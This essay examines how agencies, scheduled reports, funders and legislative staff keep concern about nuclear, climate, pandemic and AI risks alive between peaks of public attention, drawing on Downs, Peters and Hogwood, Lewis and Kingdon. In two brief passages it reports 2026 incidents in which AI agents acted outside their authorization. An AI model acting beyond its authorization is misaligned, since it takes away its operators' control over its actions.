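# How institutions keep concern about a risk going between peaks of public attention: nuclear weapons, climate, pandemics and AI

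## Public attention to risks and the bodies that outlast it

A war scare, heatwave or disease outbreak puts a danger in the news and into election campaigns, but within a few years most people are thinking about something else, whether or not the danger has shrunk. Agency inspectors, scientists drafting a report due in three years, foundation grant officers and committee aides who remember the last hearing keep working on it because it is their job. Political scientists disagree about how much this work achieves when public attention is low. This question is older for nuclear weapons, climate change and pandemics than for artificial intelligence, whose dangers drew wide public attention only in the past decade or so.

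### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The American economist Anthony Downs gave the standard account of these waves in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). Writing two years after the first Earth Day, the nationwide environmental demonstration of April 1970, he asked how long Americans would stay interested in pollution. He argued that public interest in a domestic problem mostly follows its own course, regardless of what happens to the problem. He called this course the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages.

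In the pre-problem stage, a bad condition already alarms some experts or interest groups, but the public has not noticed it. Downs thought that conditions are usually far worse at this point than they will be once people care. Then comes "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm", often after a dramatic event. People are frightened but confident that the country can fix the problem quickly, and politicians come under pressure to agree. People then slowly realize what a solution would require of them. Smog was one of Downs's examples. Cars cause much of it, and millions of Americans who dislike smog also like to drive, so a real cure would take something away from the people asking for it. Interest declines as some people get discouraged, others avoid thinking about the subject because it feels threatening, and many get bored. By this time, the public has usually begun to discover a newer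 issue. The old one enters the post-problem stage, a long period of reduced attention with occasional revivals.

Downs concluded that problems which have been through the cycle receive more attention and effort, on average, than problems the public has yet to discover. While interest was high, government may have created new institutions, programs and policies, which, he wrote, "almost always persist and often have some impact" after attention has moved elsewhere. An old problem may also recapture public interest now and then, or part of it may become attached to whatever problem is currently in the news.

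Downs's main example of a lasting institution was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which President Johnson's administration created in 1964 to run the War on Poverty. Downs noted that it still existed in 1972, and that many of its programs had done well on far less money than it would take to reduce poverty decisively. President Nixon tried to dismantle the office in 1973 but only partly succeeded, and it was renamed in 1974. The Reagan administration closed the office in 1981, but most of its programs continued in the Department of Health and Human Services.

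Peters and Hogwood tested Downs's cycle statistically in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985). They observed that Downs had based it on his own impression of events and had counted nothing. They also noted that he described the public but never made clear at what point government acts. The timing matters because an issue can fade and leave nothing behind if people discover the cost of solving the problem before the legislature acts. If they discover it afterwards, from the effects of the new law, programs and agencies already exist, and these will "not automatically self-destruct" when interest drops.

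Downs expected the cycle only for problems that hurt a minority of the population (usually under 15 percent), arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful few, and are not, or are no longer, exciting in themselves. He had in mind problems such as poverty, racism and bad public transport. He expected attention to the environment to last longer than attention to most problems, as the conservative blog Power Line has pointed out. Nuclear war, pandemics and AI do not fit his conditions neatly. A nuclear war or a severe pandemic would hurt nearly everybody, but in most years it hurts almost nobody, so people have no daily reminder of it. Attention to such risks may well rise and fall in the same way, even where Downs's reasons for the cycle do not apply.

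### Public attention, official attention and capacity

Three different things can go up and down here, and it is easy to run them together.

Public attention is how much the public and the news media notice an issue at a given time. Researchers measure it with polls or by counting news articles or internet searches. Gupta (2015), in a handbook chapter on Downs's essay, distinguishes paying attention to an issue from holding a view on it. The National Academies' *Linking Science and Technology to Society's Environmental Goals* (1996) describes a similar distinction made by Robert Cameron Mitchell, who studied American attitudes to the environment. He separated the strength of people's concern about an issue from its salience, which is "how much immediate personal interest people have" in it. For example, someone can care strongly about clean rivers but go months without thinking about them.

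Official attention is how much governments and legislatures act on an issue, through hearings, laws, budgets or changes to agencies. Peters and Hogwood thought changes to agencies were the best sign of it, because founding, replacing or abolishing an organization takes an explicit decision and often a statute, whereas a budget can grow because more people qualify for a benefit. They admitted that this sign can mislead. A reorganization sometimes changes only the organization chart, and the Army Corps of Engineers changed its whole approach to the environment without changing its structure much.

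Capacity means the people, knowledge, money and legal powers available to act on a risk, whether or not the public is watching.

American environmental policy shows how far public attention to a risk and the institutions that deal with it can diverge. In 1965 the pollster George Gallup gave a sample of Americans a list of ten national problems and asked which three the government should attend to most. Seventeen percent picked air and water pollution, which ranked ninth. Concern peaked in late April 1970, just after Earth Day, when 53 percent picked it and only crime ranked higher. The pollster Louis Harris also asked people to name the biggest problems without giving them a list, and mentions of pollution dropped sharply after 1970. By 1977 most people named the cost of living and unemployment. *Environment an Enduring Concern*, a review of the decade's polls in the magazine *Resources*,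 attributed the drop to rival issues and to the news, which had given the environment little prominence since 1972 apart from the occasional oil spill.

But concern rose. When Harris asked directly about air pollution, 34 percent of the public called it "very serious" in 1973 and 66 percent did in the autumn of 1976, even though almost six in ten believed the country was making progress against pollution. In 1977, 47 percent thought the government was spending too little on the environment and 11 percent thought it was spending too much. A researcher with only the open question would have concluded that Americans had stopped caring, when they had only stopped bringing the subject up.

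The Nixon administration set up the Environmental Protection Agency, the main federal body in the field, at the end of 1970, and the agency grew for most of the decade. By the EPA's own figures, its workforce rose from 4,084 in fiscal year 1970 to 9,077 in 1973, 11,315 in 1977 and 13,078 in 1980. Most of that growth came after pollution had stopped being one of the public's top concerns. Official attention also outlasted the peak in public concern. Congress passed several strong environmental laws after 1970, and Peters and Hogwood counted 22 changes to federal environmental organizations between 1970 and mid-1982, compared with 11 in the 1960s. The EPA's budget changed too erratically to be a good measure of political interest. It fell from about $2.4 billion in fiscal 1973 to about $0.5 billion in 1974, even though the agency gained more than 600 staff that year, and then rose to $5.5 billion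 by 1978.

An agency can also lose capacity without being abolished, so counting agencies would miss the loss. The Reagan administration took office in 1981 wanting a smaller EPA, and by fiscal 1983 the agency had 10,832 staff, about a sixth fewer than in 1980. It did not pass its 1980 level again until 1987. The second Trump administration cut faster. The Environmental Protection Network's *Staffing Fact Sheet Feb 2026* (2026) gives 16,155 staff in January 2025 and 12,198 that September, a loss of about a quarter in eight months. The September figure was below the 12,856 that the administration had given Congress as its target for fiscal 2026. The network is a group of former EPA employees who oppose the cuts, but both staffing figures come from the agency, the later one from a staffing plan that journalists obtained through a freedom-of-information request. In both periods officials paid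 the EPA a lot of attention, but it was hostile.

### What counts as a standing body

A standing body is a public or private organization with continuing staff, money or duties devoted to an issue. A commission that reports once and disbands does not qualify, nor does a protest march or a single summit. Four kinds of standing body matter for the risks discussed here.

Government agencies are the most familiar of these bodies. An agency like the EPA can have inspectors, laboratories and the legal power to compel companies to act, but it depends on the legislature and the executive for all three.

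International processes that run on a schedule have few permanent employees, but their next report or meeting comes due whether or not the public is interested. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body in which scientists assess climate research, has issued a major assessment every five to eight years since 1990, and governments meet at a UN climate conference nearly every year.

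Privately funded organizations include philanthropic foundations and the research nonprofits that depend on their grants. An election cannot directly close these organizations, but they can close if a donor loses interest.

Legislative staff brief elected members, prepare hearings and draft bills. Some work for a committee, some for a research service shared by the whole legislature, and some are experts who spend a year in a member's office on a fellowship. They have no power to act on a risk themselves, but they retain knowledge of the subject and of earlier attempts to legislate on it.

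Some groups only partly qualify as standing bodies. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that US House members from both parties had formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen members. They plan to help write AI bills and to act as a rapid-response group when an AI system malfunctions or is compromised, drawing on their contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies. On paper this is a continuing duty, but House caucuses have no budget or staff of their own, so the work will fall to members' aides, who have other responsibilities. A select committee on AI would be much closer to a standing body. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January 2027, had declined to rule one out, but some incoming chairs of existing committees were reportedly lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction.

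### Attention to AI risk since 2014

AI risk here means the danger that advanced AI systems will cause large-scale harm, either through misuse or by acting in ways their operators did not intend. Its first modern wave of attention came in 2014–15, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, newspapers widely repeated warnings from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk, and AI researchers signed an open letter calling for work on safety. Attention was low from 2016 to 2021, though private funders kept making grants to researchers. OpenAI's release of the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022 led to a much larger peak in 2023, with more open letters and, that November, the first international summit on AI safety, hosted by the British government. Interest weakened in 2024 and 2025, then rose again in 2026 after incidents in which AI agents (systems that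 carry out tasks on their own, using software tools) acted outside their authorization. This chronology is based on events, which are weak evidence of how much attention people paid. The depth of the 2016–2021 trough and the size of the drop after 2023 are only impressions, like Downs's of ecology, until they are checked against a count of articles or searches, or a poll question repeated in the same words over the years. In an NBC exit poll at the November 2026 midterm elections, cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. But many opponents of data centers are worried about electricity bills and water, so the poll cannot show how many voters had unsafe AI systems in mind, and a single poll cannot show a rise.

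### Three views of what standing bodies do

People who have studied periods of low public attention in other fields disagree about what standing bodies do during them. One view is that these bodies sustain concern about an issue by retaining the people, knowledge and proposals that a government will need when public attention returns. Another is that they depend on the same attention and politics as everything else, so they lose money, staff and influence when interest fades, perhaps after a delay. A third is that they sustain concern only by narrowing the issue to the parts they can study or discuss without endangering themselves.

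## The case that standing bodies keep a risk issue alive

The people who make this case argue that the first wave of alarm leaves behind offices responsible for the danger, staff who know the subject, scheduled reports and drafts of failed bills. These give officials something to start from when an accident or an outbreak renews public interest. Supporters do not think an agency can stop that interest from fading.

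In *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones describe American policy as long stretches of routine broken by bursts of rapid change. Legislators create and overhaul agencies during the bursts, when many people are watching. The agencies, and the procedures and goals their founders gave them, remain after interest fades, and Baumgartner and Jones think they may be "the most important legacies" of an issue's time on the public agenda. *Essays on Policy Dynamics* points out that governments, like people, have limited attention. Congress can debate only a few subjects in a given month, but hundreds of agencies can each work on their own subject at once.

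Peters and Hogwood add that once a program exists, its advocates no longer have to persuade legislators that the problem is the government's business. The program also has employees with jobs to protect, and clients who may have a legal right to be consulted. Peters and Hogwood distinguish three things that can happen to a government body. In maintenance it continues with the same task, in succession one or more new bodies replace it and deal with a similar problem, and in termination the government abolishes it without a replacement. If standing bodies do keep issues alive, termination should be by far the rarest of the three.

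### Experts on the payroll

A salary lets a specialist keep thinking about a danger when nobody is asking about it. The best-known theory of how such people gain influence comes from the political scientist Peter Haas, who defined an epistemic community in *Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination* (1992) as a network of professionals with recognized expertise in a subject and an authoritative claim to knowledge that bears on policy. Its members may come from different disciplines, but they share values that give them a reason to act, beliefs about what causes the problem, standards for judging evidence, and a practical project they think will make people better off. The journal issue that Haas introduced includes the case of a network of experts who helped bring about controls on the gases that damage the ozone layer.

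The process Haas described starts when officials face a problem they do not understand, which they often admit only after a crisis. They ask specialists for advice and delegate some responsibility to them. Some of the specialists then gain power inside ministries and the secretariats of international organizations, where they can shape policy without waiting for another crisis. Haas allowed that this delegation could outlast the original shock. According to *Epistemic communities, world order, and the creation of a reflective research program* (1992), the concluding article of the same issue, expert networks keep their influence mainly through the institutions they help to create.

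Governments certainly created specialist posts. Haas reported that around 1950 there were 70 independent countries with about 850 ministries, and by 1975 there were 140 countries with 2,500, so the average rose from 12 per country to nearly 18. Between 1972 and 1982, 118 governments set up agencies for the environment and natural resources. Pollution had already dropped down the American public's list of problems by then. The American government employed 123,927 scientific and technical staff in 1954 and 238,041 in 1983. Haas also cited research finding that professionals' sympathy with their agency's mission depends partly on their training and personal views. This suggests that a specialist may stay attached to a problem even when the agency's leaders lose interest.

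These totals cover every subject from farming to finance, so they show that governments hired experts but not how long the experts kept working on any one risk. The case studies are more relevant but also limited. Haas acknowledged that earlier research on science policy had found that scientists' influence was slight and short-lived. John Ikenberry's study in the same issue, of the economists who helped plan the post-war economic order, found that experts could agree only on subjects removed from the political fight. *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later* (Cross, 2013) observed that most later research had looked at single cases and at groups of scientists. One such case is the nuclear strategists whose ideas, according to Adler (1992), were the starting point for the treaty limiting missile defenses. Studies of cases chosen because experts were influential can show how influence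 works but not how often it fails.

### Reports, files and the women's movement

A legal duty to report keeps work on a risk going because each report has a due date. When the law requires an agency to send the legislature a report every year or every four years, the head of the agency has to assign people to write it even if nobody outside is interested. Those people need figures, so somebody has to go on collecting them. Baumgartner and Jones argue that legislators can keep officials seeing a problem in a particular way by requiring them to consider certain kinds of information. For example, the National Environmental Policy Act, which President Nixon signed on January 1, 1970, requires federal agencies to assess the environmental effects of major projects before going ahead, whatever is in the news. Reports may also bring a risk back to public attention. According to Haas, an expert network's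 findings can themselves become the shock if a report reaches the newspapers and puts pressure on officials.

The evidence for this step is thin. Baumgartner and Jones mention reporting requirements only in passing, as one of several ways the Justice Department's antitrust division differs from the Department of Commerce. They do not compare issues that have a reporting duty with issues that lack one.

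An agency's files may also help keep a risk issue alive. They include measurements, inspection records, legal opinions and abandoned drafts, which a new employee can read to find out why the last attempt to address the risk failed. This seems likely, but the best account of knowledge surviving a long period of low public attention comes from outside government.

In 1989 the sociologist Verta Taylor published a study of the American women's movement after the Second World War, when the press was hostile to feminism and few women joined feminist groups. The National Woman's Party kept going through those years. Taylor called it an abeyance structure, meaning an organization that holds a movement's members, ideas and contacts together while the movement is weak. The party was small and centralized and demanded a lot of its members, many of whom were older women who had known one another since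 the campaign for the vote. When feminism revived in the 1960s, the party could pass on a network of activists, a set of goals and tactics, and a sense of belonging to a continuing movement.

The party also passed on a text, the Equal Rights Amendment, a proposed constitutional ban on sex discrimination drafted by its founder, Alice Paul. Supporters had it introduced in Congress in 1923 and kept bringing it back for almost fifty years, until Congress passed it in 1972. Too few states ratified it before the deadline. Taylor's case therefore supports the idea that a tiny organization can preserve a proposal through decades of indifference. But the party did not lead the revival. The qualities that had kept it together made it poorly suited to thousands of new recruits, and younger activists founded their own organizations, such as the National Organization for Women in 1966. The party also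 had no public budget to lose, so its survival is better evidence about committed volunteers and private donors than about government agencies.

### Proposals that wait for a policy window

John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why a proposal has to be developed long before there is demand for it. Kingdon, a political scientist who studied how issues reach decision-makers in Washington, described three streams of activity that run mostly independently. In one, people come to see some condition as a problem. In another, specialists work out possible policies. The third is politics: elections, changes of administration and the national mood. Occasionally the streams meet and open what Kingdon called a policy window, a short time in which a proposal that had no chance can pass.

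Policymaking seldom works in the order textbooks often describe, with the problem first and the search for an answer second. Policymakers' attention often moves to another problem before anyone has had time to consider the options from scratch, so specialists may have to produce a solution before there is any demand for it (Cairney and Zahariadis 2016). Preparing a law on a technical risk involves estimating costs, checking legal powers and finding out which groups will object, which takes longer than the opportunity to pass it lasts. Staff in a standing body can do this work while public attention is low.

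Kingdon also contributed the idea of the policy entrepreneur, a person who invests time, energy, reputation and sometimes money in a proposal in the hope of a later return. *Tips for policy success*, on the Australian policy blog Power to Persuade, quotes his description of entrepreneurs who "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand". They watch for a problem they can attach their solution to.

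Baumgartner and Jones help explain why things then move so fast. Legislators and lobbyists have limited time and prefer to spend it on issues where something may happen. Even if an event such as a school shooting changes nobody's mind about gun control, it changes what each politician expects the others to do. Once enough of them expect action, joining in becomes worthwhile, and a measure that stalled for years can quickly become law. A finished draft with known supporters should raise those expectations further, although Baumgartner and Jones do not test that.

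Kingdon's theory gives this case only limited support, for two reasons. First, most policy windows close before anything is adopted, as Cairney and Zahariadis note, so a ready proposal is needed but is rarely enough. Second, policy entrepreneurs can work almost anywhere. Kingdon found them in elected office, the civil service, interest groups and research organizations. Someone has to pay them while they wait for a window, but that could as easily be a university as an agency dedicated to the risk.

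The people who found institutions are also not always worried about a risk. In *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, Baumgartner and Jones describe waves of enthusiasm in which politicians become convinced of the value of a new policy and build institutions to pursue it, often with no serious opposition. In their account of civil nuclear power, people were at first enthusiastic about cheap electricity and scientific progress. Because what an institution preserves depends on what its founders wanted, a body founded for those reasons may last for decades without keeping anybody concerned about accidents.

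### Peters and Hogwood's count of federal bodies

Most of the evidence so far consists of single stories, but Peters and Hogwood tried to count changes across federal agencies. They used the *United States Government Manual*, the official directory of these agencies, to record every founding, replacement and abolition from March 4, 1933 to July 1, 1982. They sorted the resulting 2,071 events into fifteen policy areas and a residual category, and recorded no event for an agency that simply continued.

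Their figures add up to 786 foundings and 973 successions, which leaves 312 terminations, or about 15 percent of all events. Agencies were replaced about three times as often as they were abolished. Commerce followed the usual pattern. New Deal officials founded many bodies in the 1930s, when successions were 38 percent of the events in that area, and the share rose to 76 percent in the 1940s as the government reorganized those bodies. This is good evidence that an agency's task usually continues after the agency ends.

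The environment is an exception. Of the 22 changes to federal environmental bodies between 1970 and mid-1982, six were foundings and five were successions, so the other 11 must have been terminations. The total is therefore weak evidence of lasting official attention.

Peters and Hogwood then compared organizational change with public concern. They used 79 Gallup polls from 1935 to 1981, which asked people to name the most important problem facing the country, to find the decade when concern about each of twelve policy areas peaked. In seven areas, organizational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern. In four it peaked in the decade after, and in social welfare it peaked in the decade before. The founding of new organizations matched public concern less closely, with five areas peaking in the same decade, four later and three earlier.

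The entry for commerce cannot be right. The study lists it among the areas where government acted a decade after the public, but also finds that government activity in commerce peaked in the 1930s. That would put the public peak in the 1920s, before the study's first poll. Even with that corrected, government usually reorganized when the public was worried or soon afterwards. This shows when bodies are created and rearranged, but not that they keep an issue alive when public attention is low. The result is also consistent with the view that institutions simply follow public opinion.

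Peters and Hogwood's most relevant finding is that organizational activity was on average 66 percent higher after an area's peak decade than before it. They took this as support for Downs's belief that an issue never quite returns to its old obscurity. They could test it only for areas that peaked in the 1940s or 1960s, because no area peaked in the 1950s and the others had no earlier or no later decade to compare. The areas they named were defense, international affairs, welfare, education and transportation.

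Their own table of activity does not fit that list. Education was busiest in the 1970s, with 37 percent of its changes against 23 percent in the 1960s, so it has no later decade. Housing and urban affairs peaked in the 1940s and belongs in the test, but they left it out. With housing in and education out, the figures from Peters and Hogwood look like this:

| Policy area | Peak decade | Average share of the area's changes per decade, before the peak | The same, after the peak | Changes per year, before | Changes per year, after |
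|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | 1940s | 3% | 12% | 1.9 | 4.6 |
| International affairs | 1940s | 8% | 20% | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Housing and urban affairs | 1940s | 17% | 16.3% | 2.3 | 1.5 |
| Welfare | 1960s | 10.7% | 28% | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Transportation | 1960s | 16.7% | 19% | 2.2 | 1.8 |

By share, activity in these five areas was on average about 72 percent higher after the peak. For the five areas that Peters and Hogwood named, the figure is 124 percent, and neither matches the 66 percent they reported. Activity more than doubled in welfare, defense and international affairs, rose slightly in transportation, and fell slightly in housing.

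The comparison by decade also makes the later period look more active than it was, because the decades are not the same length. The "1930s" cover less than seven years, while the "1970s" cover twelve and a half, ending in the middle of 1982. The last two columns of the table therefore show the number of changes per year. By that measure, transportation had about a fifth fewer changes a year after its peak than before, and housing had about a third fewer. The yearly rate for all five areas together rises by about a third, but without defense it rises by only about 3 percent. Downs's cycle is least likely to explain the increase in defense, because defense bodies multiplied during the Second World War and the Cold War followed. Peters and Hogwood warned that wars and energy crises do not pass through the cycle in the ordinary way.

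So the claim holds for welfare, has weaker support for international affairs, and fails for housing and transportation. There is very little evidence for it as a general law about public problems.

Even the favorable cases need careful reading. "Activity" includes abolitions, so an administration that is dismantling a field can make it look busy. Sorting by decade also puts the environmental peak of April 1970 in the same period as the Reagan administration's first eighteen months, although the officials involved had opposite aims. A reorganized agency is at most a sign of official attention, since a government can merge two transport bureaus without the public noticing.

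### How defenders of the view can reply

The best reply is that Peters and Hogwood's count misses the continued work of existing agencies, the outcome that matters most to defenders of standing bodies. An agency that does the same job under the same name for thirty years appears in the count once, when it is founded. The EPA more than tripled its staff during the 1970s, and the count would include none of that hiring. A low rate of change after a peak may mean that government lost interest, or that the bodies created during the peak were settled and working. Either could be true of housing in the 1950s. The count cannot distinguish between the two, so it can neither refute nor confirm the view that standing bodies keep an issue alive.

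Defenders can also point to the creation of new bodies, which is harder to dismiss as a reorganization of old ones. In transportation, new bodies were created at a slightly higher yearly rate after the peak than before, even though total activity fell. In welfare the rate rose by half. Housing counts against their case, since the rate there fell by more than half.

Abolishing an agency is not always a defeat. Peters and Hogwood give several reasons why replacement and abolition follow a burst of foundings. Sometimes the problem has gone away, as it had for some defense bodies after the Second World War and the Korean War. Governments that create many agencies in a hurry also make mistakes, which they later have to fix. The 11 environmental terminations might include offices that nobody needed. But not every closure can be justified this way, because some risks, such as pandemics, remain even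 in quiet years.

Finally, defenders can say that their view predicts what happens when attention returns, not how much activity there is between peaks. It predicts that officials will then use the specialists, data and drafts that standing bodies kept. Researchers can test this by studying the history of a particular risk, but not by counting agencies. It would count against the view if officials facing a second crisis ignored the existing body and started afresh, or if the body had lost its experts before anyone asked for them.

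## The case that such bodies depend on attention and politics themselves

Sceptics argue that an agency still at work decades after the scare that created it may have survived because support for its cause continued. Politicians set up a body when a danger frightens voters, and they keep funding it while enough of them have a reason to. When people who never wanted the body win power, they cut it or close it. If the sceptics are right, treating a body's survival as evidence that it sustained public concern gets the causation backwards, a problem known as reverse causation.

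The EPA's growth in the 1970s fits both accounts. It continued after public attention peaked, as defenders of standing bodies would expect, but Congress may have kept funding more inspectors because voters still wanted clean air. The agency also could not prevent the cuts of the early 1980s or of 2025.

### How often governments close agencies

Scholars long assumed that governments hardly ever close an agency. Downs wrote in 1967 that the older a bureau is, the less likely it is to die. Kaufman (1976) checked this in *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* He compared the organizations inside the federal executive departments in 1923 with those in 1973 and found that only 27 of the earlier group had disappeared.

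*The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis 2002) reports this result as 27 deaths among 421 organizations, or 6 percent. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen 2010) puts the loss at 15 percent. Both can be right if the 421 includes every organization that existed in either 1923 or 1973. Twenty-seven is 15 percent of about 180, which would be the number that existed in 1923. The rest of the 421, more than half, would appear only in the 1973 group and so could not have died before then.

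Lewis objected that the comparison misses agencies that opened and closed between its two dates, as one open from 1935 to 1943 would have. Kaufman also looked only at executive departments, whose agencies may be less likely to be closed than independent ones, and he admitted that his selection favored continuity. Lewis suspected that memory has the same bias. People can name old agencies that still exist, but few remember the Grain Futures Administration or the U.S. Shipping Board.

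Lewis followed agencies from their creation. Like Peters and Hogwood, he used the *United States Government Manual*, from which he listed 426 agencies, excluding purely advisory bodies, that the government created between 1946 and 1997. By the end of 1997, 251 had ended. Lewis puts this at 62 percent, but 251 out of 426 is 59 percent, which is the figure given in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*.

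The two studies differ even more in their yearly rates. Lewis had 6,550 observations, each covering one agency in one year, so nearly 4 percent of the agencies ended in an average year. Kaufman's 27 deaths among about 180 organizations over fifty years come to about 0.3 percent a year.

### Counting a reorganization as a death

Part of this gap comes from how each man defined the end of an organization. According to *Do innovative organisations survive longer than non-innovative organisations?* (Glor, 2013), Kaufman recorded a death only if an organization and all its components disappeared completely. Lewis counted an agency as terminated if its name, location and functions all changed, even if some of its staff carried on with the same work elsewhere. He did not count an agency that only changed its name or moved whole into a larger one.

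Under Lewis's rule, two very different closures from 1995 both count as terminations. A new Republican majority in Congress cut off funds for the Bureau of Mines, and more than 1,200 employees lost their jobs within three months. The National Biological Service also stopped being a separate agency, but most of its staff and work moved to the U.S. Geological Survey. The Wilson Quarterly cites a less dramatic case from Lewis's list, the Council on Economic Policy, which was a year old when a new Economic Policy Board absorbed it.

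Many of Lewis's 251 terminations are therefore what Peters and Hogwood would call successions, but his total does not separate the two. According to Glor, Peters and Hogwood later counted 2,245 organizational changes, of which 14 percent were terminations and 49 percent were successions. Counting both as deaths raises the share of deaths from 14 to 63 percent.

Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll (2017), in *Organizational Demography*, trace the disagreement to the interests of two groups of researchers. Those who study political control treat most restructuring, sometimes even a change of name, as an ending, because it shows politicians using their power over an agency. Those who study how institutions develop see restructuring as adaptation and count only a complete disappearance as an ending. The Tennessee Valley Authority, for example, began with flood control and hydroelectric power and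 was running nuclear plants fifty years later, a history the first group would divide into several organizations and the second would treat as one.

Someone worried about a neglected risk needs to know where an agency's staff, data and legal duties went after a reorganization, which neither Kaufman's nor Lewis's count shows. Kaufman would count a bureau as alive after a merger even if all its experts had resigned, while Lewis would count the National Biological Service as dead even though its scientists were still working in another agency. Lewis does have a good reason to take reorganizations seriously, since an agency's place in the government determines how much influence politicians have over it.

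### What happens when the other party wins

Lewis's findings on why agencies end support the sceptics better than his total does. He argued that "administrative agencies never escape the politics that created them". The coalition that founded an agency tries to protect it, and the opponents who failed to stop it try again when they can.

To test this, Lewis used a Cox proportional hazards model, which estimates how much a circumstance raises or lowers the chance that an agency will end at a particular age, given that it has lasted until then. The model requires no assumption about whether old agencies are safer than young ones. He controlled for unemployment, war, the number of new agencies and several features of the agencies themselves.

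An agency was about 67 percent more likely to end when the sitting president came from a different party than the president at its founding. The risk of termination was about twice as high when one party held both the White House and Congress. Lewis calculated that the risk more than tripled when an agency created under one party's full control came under the other's. Such an agency was about 20 percent less likely to reach age ten. A change of majority in the House had no clear effect unless the presidency changed hands too.

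Agencies that Congress created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action, although Kaufman had found no difference. Legal protection probably explains some of the difference, since a president cannot repeal a statute alone. But Congress may also be more willing to legislate for causes with wide support, and that support could then explain both the statute and the agency's survival.

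The New Deal agencies complicate the partisan explanation. Boin and colleagues studied 63 organizations from Franklin Roosevelt's first term, of which 16 still existed in 2007. Of the 47 that had ended, 83 percent did so while Democrats controlled both the presidency and Congress. More than half of the 63 lasted no longer than twelve years, so they never faced a Republican president or Congress. The eight organizations set up for economic relief survived for eight years on average, compared with 31 years for the rest. These bodies probably ended because the emergency was over, even though their political allies held power. That is consistent with the sceptics' view that a body needs continuing concern to survive, but it is weaker evidence for risks such as pandemics, which remain after an emergency ends.

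Bodies that governments create during a peak may also face a problem of timing. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, reanalyzed Lewis's data and found that an agency's risk of termination rises at first, is highest about five years after it starts work, and then falls. They argue that closing an agency is costly and hard to reverse, so politicians wait until they have learned whether it is competent and loyal. Kuipers and colleagues mention another possibility, that by then the founders have left office and the agency has not yet found new allies. Either way, a body created in a panic would be most at risk of termination at about the time when, on Downs's account, the public has lost interest.

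Public attention does not always help an agency, which may be safer without it. Carpenter and Lewis observe that agencies rarely make the news, and that the news is usually bad when they do. For example, Congress abolished the Federal Home Loan Bank Board in 1989 after the savings and loan crisis made its failures widely known.

Some agencies last because closing them is expensive and needs the agreement of too many people, so it is an overstatement to say that they last only as long as people care about the problem. Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were less likely to end when the deficit was high, which fits their argument that closing one costs money in the short run. Closing one was also harder under divided government. When Republicans proposed to abolish the Department of Energy in the 1990s, its secretary, Hazel O'Leary, told Congress that most of its programs would have to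 continue because the law required them.

On the other hand, these studies record only whether an agency ended, so they would have missed the EPA's losses in 2025.

### Disasters that bring attention back by themselves

Sceptics can also doubt that standing bodies do much to revive public attention. A severe influenza pandemic would fill the news whether or not a government office had spent the previous ten years planning for it.

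To tell the two explanations apart, a researcher would need to compare similar incidents in places with and without a standing body. If disasters alone drive attention, it should rise about as far and last about as long in both. If the bodies contribute, attention should last longer where they exist, or rise after smaller incidents, because their staff can explain to journalists why a near miss was serious.

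Countries with an agency for a risk were usually worried about it already, so it is hard to tell how much the agency sustains that concern. It would help to find bodies that closed for reasons unrelated to the risk, such as a budget deal or a landslide election. Lewis's work suggests looking at changes of party, which endanger agencies on many subjects at once. One candidate is the Office of Technology Assessment, which a new Republican majority closed in 1995. But a government that closes an agency often has little interest in its subject, so a later drop in hearings and bills could be due to the election rather than the closure. News coverage and polls would be a fairer test. Lewis's model includes neither, so it shows that agencies depend on politics but not how much they depend on public attention.

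These bodies also partly determine which incidents draw attention. Carpenter and Lewis point out that politicians often learn about a problem in sudden bursts, through the press, an investigation or an audit. People would notice a pandemic without inspectors, but a near miss at a reactor may become public only because an inspector found it.

### AI policy after ChatGPT

People who work on AI policy have had a similar argument about their own field. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argued that the policy window that opened with ChatGPT in late 2022 had been "too small for the ambitions thrown at it". SB 1047, a California bill on the safety of the most advanced AI models, had failed and left an organized opposition behind. The European Union had passed its AI Act, but the law was very unpopular in the member states that matter most to AI. Donald Trump's election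 victory had endangered President Biden's executive order on AI and the powers of the US AI Safety Institute. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office, as one would expect from Lewis's findings. Britain was an exception, because the new Labour government mostly kept its Conservative predecessors' commitments.

Leicht doubted that the effort had made comprehensive safety legislation by 2028 much more likely. It had raised awareness, but he thought AI would probably cause medium-sized harms before it became seriously dangerous, and that these "should raise awareness anyway". Meanwhile, some advocates had given officials the impression that AI-assisted pathogens were an urgent threat, and they lost credibility when later evidence suggested that the current risk was limited. Leicht acknowledged that his argument is weaker if AI becomes dangerous suddenly, without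 warning incidents.

The revival of interest in 2026, after AI agents acted outside their authorization, looks like what he predicted. But it cannot settle the question, because AI safety institutes, nonprofits and funders were already active, and nobody can observe how the public would have reacted to the same incidents without those organizations.

In a 2025 article in the newsletter Transformer, *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested*, Whittlestone, an adviser at the British think tank the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, contrasted the British AI Safety Summit of November 2023 with its successor in Paris in early 2025. The hosts in Paris called theirs an AI Action Summit, and US Vice President JD Vance said there that he had not come to talk about AI safety. Whittlestone recommended three kinds of work for periods when governments have little interest in AI safety.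 Advocates can try to make officials or the public care more. They can accept the low interest and look for measures that also serve other goals, such as defending infrastructure against cyberattacks. They can also write blueprints for regulation that has no chance now, so that they are ready if an incident changes the politics.

Whittlestone treats political interest as rising and falling largely outside advocates' control, which is close to the sceptics' view. Her third recommendation still depends on organizations that can pay people to write blueprints nobody has requested.

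### What a weak body can still do

Defenders of these bodies can accept most of this and still argue that a body unable to revive public attention, or to protect itself from a hostile government, may help officials respond faster when attention returns. Its staff already know which tests to run and which legal powers are missing. Since policy windows are short, saving a few months could decide whether a measure passes. This argument avoids the problem of reverse causation because it concerns what officials can do after an incident, whatever the reason the body survived until then.

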